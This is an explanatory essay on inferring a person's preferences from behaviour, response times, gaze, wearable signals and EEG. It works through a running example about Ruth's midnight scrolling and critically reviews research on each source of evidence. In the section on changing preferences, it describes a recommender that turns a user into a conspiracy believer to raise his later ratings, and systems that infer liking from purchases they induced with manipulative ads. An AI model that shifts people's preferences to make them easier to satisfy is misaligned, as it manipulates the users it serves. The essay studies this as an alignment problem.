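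If a planner p and a reward function R describe Ruth accurately, then the pair (−p, −R) fits her behaviour equally well, where −p reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would. The two minus signs cancel, and the program for this pair is barely longer than the program for (p, R). Favouring simpler programs therefore can't distinguish what Ruth wants from its exact opposite.

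Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, so favouring simpler accounts would mislead. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of that effect for each product and person. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. A sensible account therefore seems to need information that isn't in the behaviour. The argument is persuasive but informal, and the sign reversal doesn't depend on it.

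A programming language in which the right pair has a very short name would technically avoid the problem, but its designer would already have to know the right pair.

### Three accounts of a midnight habit

Ruth's scrolling on 22 of 30 nights is an example of this in a personal record. The table gives three accounts of it, with invented values and β set to 1.

| Account | Enjoyment tonight from scrolling | Benefit tomorrow from sleep | How she decides | Chance of scrolling |
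|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to scroll | 3 | 2 | Gives both full weight | 73% |
| She wants sleep but lacks control | 3 | 4 | Gives tomorrow half weight | 73% |
| She acts by habit | Any value | Any value | Reaches for the phone on 73% of nights regardless | 73% |

An observer who starts with some odds on each account should update them by comparing how probable each account made the night's events. The three probabilities are equal every night, so the odds never change. With ten years of logs, the observer could estimate the 73% very precisely but still have no more evidence about which account is right. Yet a good assistant would leave Ruth alone under the first account and help her put the phone away under the second. Under the third, the assistant could not learn from the log what she would like.

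More varied evidence seems to help only when it is combined with beliefs about people that the evidence doesn't supply. Suppose that every Sunday afternoon Ruth sets an app to block her feeds after eleven, and most nights she switches it off. Most people would conclude that she wants to sleep and lacks control. But her behaviour also fits the account on which she simply wants to scroll, if its reward function gives her a point for setting the blocker on Sundays and another for scrolling at midnight. It fits the habit account too, if one more habit is added. These additions are implausible because we believe that people don't set blockers for the pleasure of it, and that belief comes from outside the log. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*.

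The theorem still formally applies if we ask Ruth what she prefers. Her answer is another action in her policy, and any reward function could produce it given a suitable planner. Taking her answer as sincere is another normative assumption, though a much milder one than most.

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite motives lead to the same call. An observer who could examine her decision process could tell which motive she had, but only if they knew what each part of the process represented.

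### Models of particular biases

People constantly judge what others want and when others are being weak or foolish, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Some researchers try to write down some of these assumptions as explicit models of bias.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, include *hyperbolic discounting* in their model of how a person plans. A reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the person's discount rate, so its weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. The modelled person may not discount at all, may be *naive* and expect to stick to today's plan, or may be *sophisticated* and foresee that they won't. Their program infers the person's preferences, beliefs and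 biases together from a few observed choices.

In the test case, a person takes three walks around a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. On two walks, the person ends up eating donuts. On the other, the person takes a long way round to the café, avoiding the donut store on the direct route. Although the person eats donuts more often, the program gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who prefers the café but can't walk past a donut store without going in. A model that leaves out this temptation infers a preference for donuts, which gives no reason for the detour, so it has to treat the detour as random error.

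This shows well how one revealing choice can outweigh two ordinary ones, but the evidence for the conclusion is weak. When 50 people judged the same walks, 54% said the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The program's 0.59 rises if the modeller assumes that people rarely act at random. The walker was also invented, so the experiment could compare the program with human judges but couldn't show whether either was right.

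Behaviour that looks like giving in to temptation can have other explanations. The walker may have been heading for a noodle shop on the route without knowing it was closed, and a location log would show the same path either way. Economists have also shown in models that perfectly patient people can make choices that look hyperbolic if their forecasts are noisier for more distant events. Such people would reverse their decisions as Ruth does but would have no use for an app blocker.

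Even a correct model of the bias may not be enough to identify what a person prefers. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. Rewards one step away count for a half and rewards two steps away for a third. At home, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so a naive person, who did not anticipate this change, goes home.

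A second naive person could behave identically but get a pleasure worth 1 from joining, lose 1 by exercising and gain nothing from it later. When each choice is made, joining is worth +1 and exercising −1, as for the first person. In the noisy-choice model with β at 1, both people join 73% of the time, and 27% of those visits lead to exercise. But once the discounting is removed, exercising at the gym would gain the first person 14 and lose the second person 1. A personal trainer should therefore push only the first person to exercise, but could not tell the two apart from any number of gym records.

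Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In nearly any environment where actions affect what happens next, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour, but the best actions under the two differ once the discounting changes. This holds even with unlimited data. It is a particular problem for an assistant that tries to work out what somebody would do without the bias, because removing the bias means changing the discounting.

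Observing choices in different situations can provide the missing information. If both people could buy the benefits of exercise without exercising, only the first would. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity for people who discount consistently. A phone log, however, contains only the choices the person happened to face.

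### From impulses to goals

Armstrong took a broader approach in a 2019 research agenda for synthesising one person's values. It starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons people make between imagined situations that differ in a few respects. Ruth might picture herself tomorrow after a late night and after an early one, and prefer the second. Armstrong proposes combining many such comparisons into one utility function, using the person's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, to help weight them and settle conflicts. The inputs would include both Ruth's wish to scroll and her wish not to have that desire.

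This is consistent with the theorem, because it assumes that these mental comparisons are evidence of value and doesn't try to derive value from actions alone. But someone still has to choose the rules for combining the comparisons, and different rules could lead to different conclusions about what Ruth values. Personal records may also lack these comparisons. A log of taps contains none, though messages and diaries might contain some.

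Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, want algorithms to infer the mental state behind an action as well as predict the action. They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats, learns the owner's preferences and restocks the kitchen. Suppose the owner eats crisps late at night whenever there are some in the cupboard. A pantry that only predicts eating will keep ordering them, and its predictions will be accurate even if the owner would prefer not to eat them. *The Inversion Problem* describes the same gap between behaviour and mental state in a recommender that predicts clicks when the aim is to identify preferences, and in software that copies a radiologist's quick diagnoses when the aim is to capture considered ones. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that better technology won't fix this,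 because the algorithms are already accurate and the problem comes from biases in the behaviour they learn from.

When a person's planned and impulsive choices conflict, it is often right to give the planned ones more weight, so that Sunday's grocery order counts for more than Thursday night's crisps. But this assumes that people are wiser when they plan, and some people plan joyless weeks and are better off breaking the plan.

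### Whether a rough model is good enough

Engineers could fairly reply that this standard is too strict. No working system infers that its user hates everything she does, and people choose decent presents for each other without solving the planner problem. A mostly accurate model of someone's biases may be enough to get most of their preferences right. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data could resolve much of the ambiguity.

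*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) tests this reply mathematically and partly supports it. If the noisy-choice model is correct, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the system uses the learned reward function in the environment where it was learned, but this is not guaranteed in a new environment.

It also disappears if the model is slightly wrong about how the person discounts the future or about what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite functions score 1 and nearly unrelated ones score about 0.5. Any mistake in the model, however small, can lead to an error of about 0.5 in the learned function.

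Suppose, for example, that putting the phone down loses Ruth 995 units of enjoyment tonight and gains her 1,000 tomorrow, and that she gives tomorrow a weight of 0.994. The gain feels like 994, so scrolling seems better by 1 and she scrolls 73% of the time. A model that has the loss right but gives tomorrow full weight will infer that sleep gains her only 994, and wrongly conclude that she is better off scrolling. Here an error of 0.006 in one weight reverses the answer, but an error of the same size hardly matters in the earlier table, where Ruth gives tomorrow half weight. A model that used 0.506 instead of 0.5 would infer a benefit from sleep of 3.95 instead of 4, which still exceeds the 3 from scrolling.

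So these are worst cases, and they matter most when large benefits and drawbacks nearly cancel out. The experiments that Skalse and Abate review gave more mixed results. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in 2021 that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found in 2020 that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. Phone logs are especially weak evidence of those options. Ruth's log doesn't show that she couldn't switch the phone off on the nights when her father's hospital might ring. Researchers could instead try to learn the biases from data, but Shah and colleagues ran into serious practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019.

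Accurate prediction on more of the same data does not test any of this. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* proposes a better test: whether the inferred quantity predicts well in a wide variety of situations, including ones where somebody intervenes. For example, Ruth could leave her charger in the kitchen for two weeks. If she wants to scroll, she will probably fetch the phone. If she was acting by habit, she may hardly notice that it is gone, and if she lacked control, she may choose to keep the charger in the kitchen afterwards. The theorem still allows far-fetched alternatives, but with ordinary assumptions about people, these two weeks would be better evidence than another year of undisturbed nights.

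A rough model is probably good enough to suggest another film to someone who is already choosing films. It is much less trustworthy when an agent uses a preference inferred from scrolling to plan the person's evening.

### Preferences that change

So far Ruth has had fixed preferences, but people also have to find out what they like. Someone with a new film subscription may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models such a person as a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who sees only the choices can identify the best option well enough by assuming that it is whatever the person chose last. The observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the upper limit on the learner's total loss.

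The observer can't count on learning how much the person likes everything else. For any method of inference, there is some no-regret learner for whom its errors never go away. A person who has settled on thrillers may stop watching comedies, and then the observer can't tell from the record whether comedies came a close second. Someone whose choices settle into the noisy-choice pattern is more informative, because they keep trying every option at a rate that depends on how much they like it. The observer can then recover the whole reward function from the frequencies, if β is known and the sum of the rewards is fixed in advance.

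In this model, the film viewer's taste already existed and had to be discovered. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers tastes that change, sometimes because of the AI system. At each moment the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change this state.

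In the main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob, a user. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of these ratings will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The original Bob would never want this, even if he were to become a believer, but the converted Bob would always want it, so no behaviour by the system is best according to both. After the conversion, Bob's viewing record would show that he was satisfied with the recommendations.

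The paper compares eight rules for whose evaluation should count, and finds a weakness in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays if it works |
| The person at the start | The system resists a genuine change of mind |
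| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help them develop any better |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only permitted behaviour |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait pays, because the loss of trust comes later |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designers | The designers must decide which version is right |
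| Every version the person could become, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may again be the only permitted behaviour |

Planning further ahead removes some bad incentives and creates others. A system that plans several steps ahead can predict that clickbait will reduce the user's trust, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. The same foresight also makes converting Bob worthwhile. Serving a person's original wishes can go badly too. A man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet may hate the life once he has it, and a system that serves that ambition would keep him writing.

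Armstrong and Mindermann describe a cruder version of the problem, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they love the products. Regular retraining may not correct this, because once Bob believes conspiracy theories, he will ask for more, and a system that learns from his latest choices will supply them.

To detect such influence, an observer would need to know how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. A record that begins on the day Ruth installs her assistant can't show this. Her older logs come closest, but they become less useful as her life changes for other reasons, such as her father's illness.

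## Gaze, response times and bodily signals

Choices alone can't show whether Ruth has a weak preference that she follows consistently or a strong one that she follows erratically. Measurements taken around the moment of choice may help distinguish the two. A phone can time each tap, a webcam can estimate where she is looking, and a watch can record her pulse and skin temperature. Of these, response time has the clearest theoretical link to preference.

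### How long a choice takes

The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology and neuroscience, treats a decision between two options as a build-up of noisy evidence. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches an upper bound at +a, and the second if it reaches a lower bound at −a. The drift, v, is the average rate of the build-up and represents how much more the person values the first option. A large drift carries the evidence to a bound quickly. When the options are nearly equal, noise pushes the evidence back and forth, so the decision takes longer and is harder to predict. A cautious person has bounds further apart.

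Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give these formulas for noise of one unit:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The first is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 2av. If we code the two choices as +1 and −1, their mean is tanh(av), and therefore:

mean choice / mean time = v / a

At the moment of decision, the evidence equals a times the coded choice, so its average is a times the mean coded choice. Because the noise averages out to zero, the average evidence is also v times the mean decision time. Setting these two averages equal gives the ratio.

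The table applies the formulas to three pairs of films, with a = 1. The last column, also derived from the model, gives the number of comparisons that a system ignoring response times needs for each one needed by a system that uses them, at equal precision.

| Drift v | Chance of picking the preferred film | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time | Comparisons needed without times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
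| 0.2 (weak) | 60% | 0.197 | 0.987 | 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 2 (strong) | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.482 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 (stronger) | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.332 | 3 | 34 |

Response times add almost nothing to the choices when a preference is weak, but a great deal when it is strong, because the choices then hardly vary. In twenty comparisons, drift rates of 2 and 3 would both usually produce nineteen or twenty choices of the same option, but the decisions would take about a third less time at the higher rate.

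Response times also help resolve the ambiguity in Ruth's log, where the choices reveal only the product of a and v. A hasty person with a = 1 and v = 0.2 and a cautious one with a = 2 and v = 0.1 both pick the first option 60% of the time, but the hasty person takes about 1 unit of time on average and the cautious one nearly 4. Once the product is known, an observer can use the average time to find the ratio a/v, and then work out a and v separately.

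This depends on the model being right. The model sets everyone's noise at one unit, but doubling a person's noise, drift and bounds together would leave their choices and response times unchanged. Comparing drifts between people therefore requires a further assumption. Response times are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers them too. If Ruth reaches for her phone within half a second every midnight, her speed implies a strong preference under the model, but a habit would be just as fast.

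### Learning from fewer comparisons

Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips look the same in the log, but a customer who hesitates first probably dislikes the product less. To test this, the researchers took three datasets of real choices and response times, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, and simulated further answers. Errors in finding a person's favourite option fell consistently when the method used response times. However, the simulated answers followed the model exactly, so these results can't show how well the method works when real people's behaviour departs from it.

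*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the approach to the reward models used to train AI systems. It proves that with choices alone, the error in a simple reward model grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes it grow far more slowly. Its tests used synthetic and partly synthetic data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that a model given a few of a new person's choices as examples can't always adapt to that person's preferences, but that it can if it is also given the response times and people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

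Real response times have been less helpful so far. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume only that a given person decides faster when the preference is stronger, rather than relying on the exact formulas. Their method ranks each person's comparisons separately by speed, so it never compares a slow reader with a fast one. In simulations, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a method that used choices alone. Response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. The workers had also rated and justified their choices, which probably obscured how long each decision took. Agreement among four raters was a much better guide to the strength of a preference, but it can't be measured from one person's record.

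Another problem is that response times include the time spent reading the options. Li and colleagues treat the time a person needs to take in the options as a known constant, and their simulations suggest that ignoring it does little harm. This is reasonable for pictures of snacks, but reading two long chatbot answers could take up most of the response time, and reading time varies with the text.

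Response times could also improve population models. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can recover the average strength of preference in an anonymous group, even if each person answers only once. The method also worked on a real dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards. It assumes that everyone has the same bounds, so it would underestimate the strength of a cautious person's preferences. Standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet record response times.

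### What the eyes add

People's gaze partly reveals a decision as they make it. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images. Participants looked at both images about equally until roughly a second before they pressed a key, then shifted their gaze towards the one they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time.

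Where a person looked last predicted their choice 76% of the time. The other gaze measurements alone predicted it 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model was tested on people whose data it hadn't used, so the pattern carries over from one person to another. But people looked at the chosen image only slightly longer overall, 2.30 seconds against 2.13 for the other image. Much of the information therefore arrives only a second before the person gives their answer anyway. Gaze would be more useful to a system when people are browsing without choosing, but then they may never make that final shift of gaze towards the image they prefer.

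Gaze was also a modest guide to confidence. People switched between the images 0.38 times a second when they were unsure and 0.31 times a second when they were confident. The number of switches identified confident choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. The low accuracy of response time is another reason for caution about the methods above. Decisions took 11 seconds on average, and people presumably spent some of that time reading the prompt and inspecting the images.

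Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried the same idea outside the laboratory with ordinary webcams. Fifty-nine crowdworkers questioned chatbots and compared 695 pairs of answers while a website logged their gaze and mouse position ten times a second. Models given only the text predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time. Adding gaze and mouse data raised this to 64%, while adding only mouse data gave 63% and adding only gaze data gave 61%. The 64% is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements with the help of data they later tested on. Accuracy was 61% when they used all the measurements.

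Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight small language models. Training on predictions from text and mouse movements improved the models' answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, and adding gaze cut the gain to 0.19. Training on the workers' own stated preferences improved them by only 0.11, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a confidence level for each answer. Another language model scored the answers, so the results don't show that mouse movements reveal what people want better than people can say it themselves.

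Gaze is hard to interpret mainly because people look at things for many reasons. They linger on a sentence because it is confusing or on a face because it looks wrong. Chang and colleagues found that reading patterns also depended on the answer's length, its position on the left or right, and the reader's personal style, and that a few people barely read at all. Better models of attention may help a little, though they still measure what people attend to rather than what they prefer. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats attention as spread around the point of gaze, since readers also take in nearby letters, and its model predicted preferences better than a baseline. Gaze can also influence a preference while it is forming, so a screen that draws the eye to one option may help create the preference that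 the system then records.

Pupil size is harder still to interpret. Pupils widen when someone concentrates or is emotionally aroused, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly, so in principle they could show how much an option matters to a person. But they also respond strongly to light, so they will be smaller for a snow scene than for a night scene, whichever the viewer prefers. An experimenter can match the brightness of two pictures, but when someone uses a phone on a train, the light changes with the sun, the tunnels and the screen. Even under constant light, Ruth's pupils could widen because she loves a film or because she is struggling to follow the plot.

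### From pulse to inferred state

A watch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back, which varies with blood flow. Some devices also measure skin conductance, which rises with sweat. Software divides these signals into windows, often a few minutes long, and reduces each to *features* such as average heart rate, variation in the time between beats, or the number of sudden rises in conductance. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses the features to predict a state, such as "stressed". Inferring a preference takes one more step, from the state to what the person would like.

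Inferring what someone wants from their bodily state is often guesswork, since some stressed people want to lie down and others want to go dancing. Roy and Dietz (2019), in *A Model for Using Physiological Conditions for Proactive Tourist Recommendations*, proposed estimating six states, including relaxed, hungry and drunk, and multiplying them by a table of weights to score five kinds of activity. The system might suggest something restful to a stressed tourist and something intellectual to a relaxed one. They planned to learn the weights from tourists' behaviour but didn't test the proposal on anyone.

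A more basic problem is that heart rate and skin conductance mainly track what psychologists call *arousal*, which is how activated a person is, rather than *valence*, which is how pleasant the experience feels. Ruth's pulse may rise to 88 when her brother rings with good news from the hospital and again when he rings with bad news, so a system that sought out whatever raised her pulse would treat the two calls alike. A low pulse is also ambiguous, since it fits both contentment and boredom. A raised heart rate may not even have an emotional cause. *Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) points out that it can come from exercise, stress or a cup of coffee.

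The same reading also means different things in different people. Suppose Ruth's heart rate at 11 p.m. averages 68, with a standard deviation of 8. A reading of 88 is 2.5 standard deviations above her average. If Daniel's averages 84 with the same spread, 88 is only half a standard deviation above his. A single threshold would either miss Ruth's unusual evening or flag Daniel's ordinary one. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), a comparison of models for detecting mental load, stress and exercise, found that performance dropped significantly on people the models hadn't seen, and recommends adapting the models to each user. A personal baseline also needs updating as fitness, medication and sleep change. It can show that tonight is unusual for Ruth, but not whether she is happy or upset.

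### From the laboratory to a hospital ward

Most research on detecting stress has not been done in everyday conditions. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a 2025 review, found that only 9 of 29 stress studies were, and that 21 had small samples. Laboratory studies use better sensors, keep people still, and control their caffeine and exercise. Outside the laboratory, watches slip, wearers move about, and all the other influences on the body vary at once, as *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* describes.

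Stress is hard to detect in nurses at work because they are on their feet and often under pressure. *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* reports that wrist signals that looked useful in a controlled experiment became weak and unstable in data from nurses. In the controlled data, a single measure of skin conductance did as well as the alternatives or better. No method, including more complicated models, reliably detected stress in the nurses.

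*FEEL* (2026), which compared emotion-recognition models across many datasets, is more encouraging. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Models trained on laboratory data scored up to 0.76 in other settings, but inconsistently. Models trained on data from partly controlled settings did better, and the best scored 0.88 on real-world data for valence (whether an experience is pleasant). That score is only tentative evidence against the claim that bodily signals don't reveal valence, because it was the highest of many results and F1 depends on how common each answer is. If 79% of moments were pleasant, a program that called every moment pleasant would also score 0.88 for detecting pleasant moments.

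Transfer probably depends on how closely the training conditions resemble daily life, and physical activity seems to be the worst obstacle. Some researchers have therefore chosen a more modest goal. *Take it Personally* (2026) trains on real-life data to detect only whether a person is having an intense emotion, not which emotion it is. This is more realistic, but even a perfect detector would not show whether an assistant should arrange more of these moments.

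### Which scrolling sessions people regret

Regret is closer to an endorsed preference than a tap or a pulse is, because it involves judging that another choice would have been better. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether data from a phone and a smartwatch could predict regret. For a week, 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, wore an $80 watch that took readings for one minute in every five. An app logged their phone use and asked them after social media sessions to rate their regret about the session from 1 to 7, which produced 1,445 rated sessions. The researchers counted a session as regretted if its rating was above that person's median, and 34% of sessions were.

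The models used only information from before each session began. The table gives their average AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen regretted session above a randomly chosen session that was not regretted. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data | Tested on people whose sessions the model had learned from | Tested on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Phone context only | 0.732 | 0.536 |
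| Watch only | 0.701 | 0.565 |
| Phone context and watch | 0.740 | 0.555 |

Adding the watch to the phone data raised the score by 0.008 for known people and 0.019 for new ones, and both gains are well within the variation between runs or people. Two of the 21 people had no usable watch data, so the comparison also isn't quite fair. Among the other 19, five people reached a score of 0.70 with the phone alone and five with both sources, and four people were in both groups.

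The combined model kept four features: screen time today, screen time yesterday, yesterday's step count and the day of the week. Both it and the watch-only model dropped heart rate and skin temperature, so neither measure contributed to the small gain. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists both measures among the top watch predictors, which contradicts its table of features. An ordinary phone can count steps, so this experiment gives almost no reason to collect heart-rate data.

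The scores for known people may also be too high. The researchers split each person's sessions at random, so the model could train on a session from Wednesday morning and be tested on one from that afternoon. Every session on a given day has the same value for the previous day's step count, so the model could use that value to identify the day. It could then recognise a bad Wednesday without learning anything that would help it predict the following week. This is a risk in any test on one person's time series.

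People reported whether they had spent more or less time than they intended, which no sensor measured. This gap was about twice as strongly related to regret as the length of the session was. In a model that included both, the effect of length halved and the effect of the gap barely changed. Some of the gap's association with regret may arise because people answered the two questions at the same moment, and someone who regrets a session may remember having planned a shorter one. Still, a few such answers from Ruth would help to distinguish wanting to scroll from lacking control.

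### An agent that adjusts the room

Mun and colleagues' Affective Agent is a design for a system that reads signals from a wearable and adjusts the lighting, temperature or sound in a room. It runs on a small computer that the user keeps, so no data has to leave the device. Every five minutes, software summarises the signals and three classifiers estimate stress, mental load and thermal comfort. A language model with about half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, then decides whether to intervene, wait or do nothing.

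The language model is the same for every user, and personalisation comes from a stored memory of the last five interventions and of longer-term patterns, such as a lower pulse in the mornings. For the first two days the agent uses population defaults. It treats a preference as learned only after at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity, and can revise it later. Before acting, the model writes an assessment of the evidence and checks it against the user's history and schedule. In one example, it detects signs of stress but keeps any change small because it has little evidence about this user.

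The evaluation used 14 simulated users and 1,600 decision points. Two versions of the agent made the right decision 78% and 81% of the time, compared with 48% for a set of fixed rules. In the 78% version, removing the memory lowered accuracy to 73%, and removing the second check lowered it to 72%. Removing the memory had a larger effect on choosing what to adjust, where accuracy fell from 86% to 61%. The agent's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 26 to 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for the fixed rules. Each decision took between 54 and 83 seconds, so the user might have left the room before the agent decided.

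These figures support the claim that a very small model can combine bodily signals, context and history on a cheap device. They don't show that anyone would like the result, because the simulator also supplied the answers counted as correct. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users never reject help because of a mood or change their preferences with the situation. The agent also stores how the user's body responded soon after each adjustment, as evidence of whether the adjustment helped. That makes sense for someone who wants to calm down, but if Ruth has friends round and the music on, a system that counts a falling pulse as success will learn to turn the volume down.

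## Brain signals as evidence of preference

A person's pulse can rise for good news or bad, so some researchers have looked for clearer evidence in the brain. Their most developed method detects the brain's response to a system's mistake and uses it to train that system. Measuring how much a person values something is harder, and most of that research needs a brain scanner.

### What the instruments measure

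Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the electrical activity of large groups of neurons through electrodes on the scalp. It takes hundreds of readings a second, so it can distinguish a reaction at 0.2 seconds from one at 0.4. But the skull blurs the signal, so EEG shows only roughly where the activity is. It also mainly registers activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Blinks, jaw movements and slipping electrodes can obscure the response.

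Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks blood flow and oxygen, which change when neurons are active. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres anywhere in the brain. But these changes come several seconds after the neurons fire, and the person has to lie still in a large, expensive machine. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, or fNIRS, measures similar changes by shining infrared light through the skull, but the light reaches only the surface of the cortex.

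| Technique | Timing | Where it measures | Use by one person over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Thousandths of a second | Cortex, roughly located | Possible with a headset that needs refitting each time |
| fNIRS | Seconds | Surface of the cortex | Possible with a headband |
| fMRI | Seconds | Whole brain, in detail | Occasional appointments |

EEG is relatively cheap and portable, and most commercial brain interfaces use it, as Donoso notes in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Laboratories reduce its noise by averaging repeated trials; 100 trials cut random noise to a tenth. Ruth's brother rings only once, so her assistant would have to interpret a single response. It would also have to adjust for changes in her tiredness and in the fit of the headset, and none of the experiments below followed anyone for months.

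### From an error response to a reward

An *error-related potential* is a brief electrical brain response that occurs when a person notices an error, including one made by another person or a machine. It occurs involuntarily, whether the person sees, hears or feels the error. An AI system could therefore get feedback on every action without asking anyone to press a button.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues tested an early version of this method in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). They recorded EEG from five people watching a program play three simple games. The program moved every 1.5 seconds, and a classifier used the EEG recorded after each move to estimate whether the observer had noticed a mistake. Its average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.89 for a maze, 0.83 for catching a falling egg and 0.77 for moving a cursor to a target.

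The simplest way to use these estimates was to penalise the program whenever the classifier detected an error. This made it learn faster, but the observer had to watch about 2,070 moves, which takes 52 minutes. In another version, the observer watched only 20 sample games beforehand, which takes about 13 minutes. The researchers then used the noisy-choice model to score every move, as if the observer's brain responses were choices. Moves that drew no error response tended to get higher scores. The program received these scores as an extra reward, which faded as it gained experience, and it learned up to 2.25 times as fast as without them.

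A classifier trained on the egg game also worked on the maze, with an AUC of 0.81, while one trained on the cursor game did less well, at 0.69. Such transfer is useful because a new task may have no labelled examples to train on if nobody knows which moves are mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also argue that brain signals are more accurate than manual feedback. They asked online workers to press one key for a right move in a maze and another for a wrong one. At the same pace of one move every 1.5 seconds, the workers correctly labelled only 53% of wrong moves, even after the researchers excluded the quarter who had responded to fewer than half the moves. But this compares anonymous workers at home with volunteers in a laboratory, so it can't show that a person's brain signals are more accurate than the same person's button presses.

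Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, applied the method to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting other objects. It works as follows:

1. The arm moves.
2. The system takes a two-second segment of EEG.
3. A small neural network estimates the probability, p, that the segment contains an error-related potential.
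4. The system turns this into a reward of 1 − p. If p is 0.8, the reward is 0.2, and if p is 0.1, the reward is 0.9.
5. The system combines this reward with others for finishing the task and avoiding collisions, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring moves more likely.

With EEG feedback, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts in the last third of training. It never succeeded when its only feedback was a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a reward that engineers had designed to guide it along an ideal path. Kim and colleagues call the EEG results comparable to those with the engineered reward, which seems generous, although results varied widely between runs.

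The neural network was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, which can be enough for the arm to learn. Suppose the network labels 75% of moves correctly and gives a reward of 1 for each move it labels good and 0 for each it labels bad. Good moves then earn 0.75 on average and bad moves 0.25. Random errors shrink this gap but don't reverse it, so the arm can still learn from more examples, about nine times as many at 70% accuracy as at 90%. But extra examples won't help if the observer consistently overlooks one kind of mistake.

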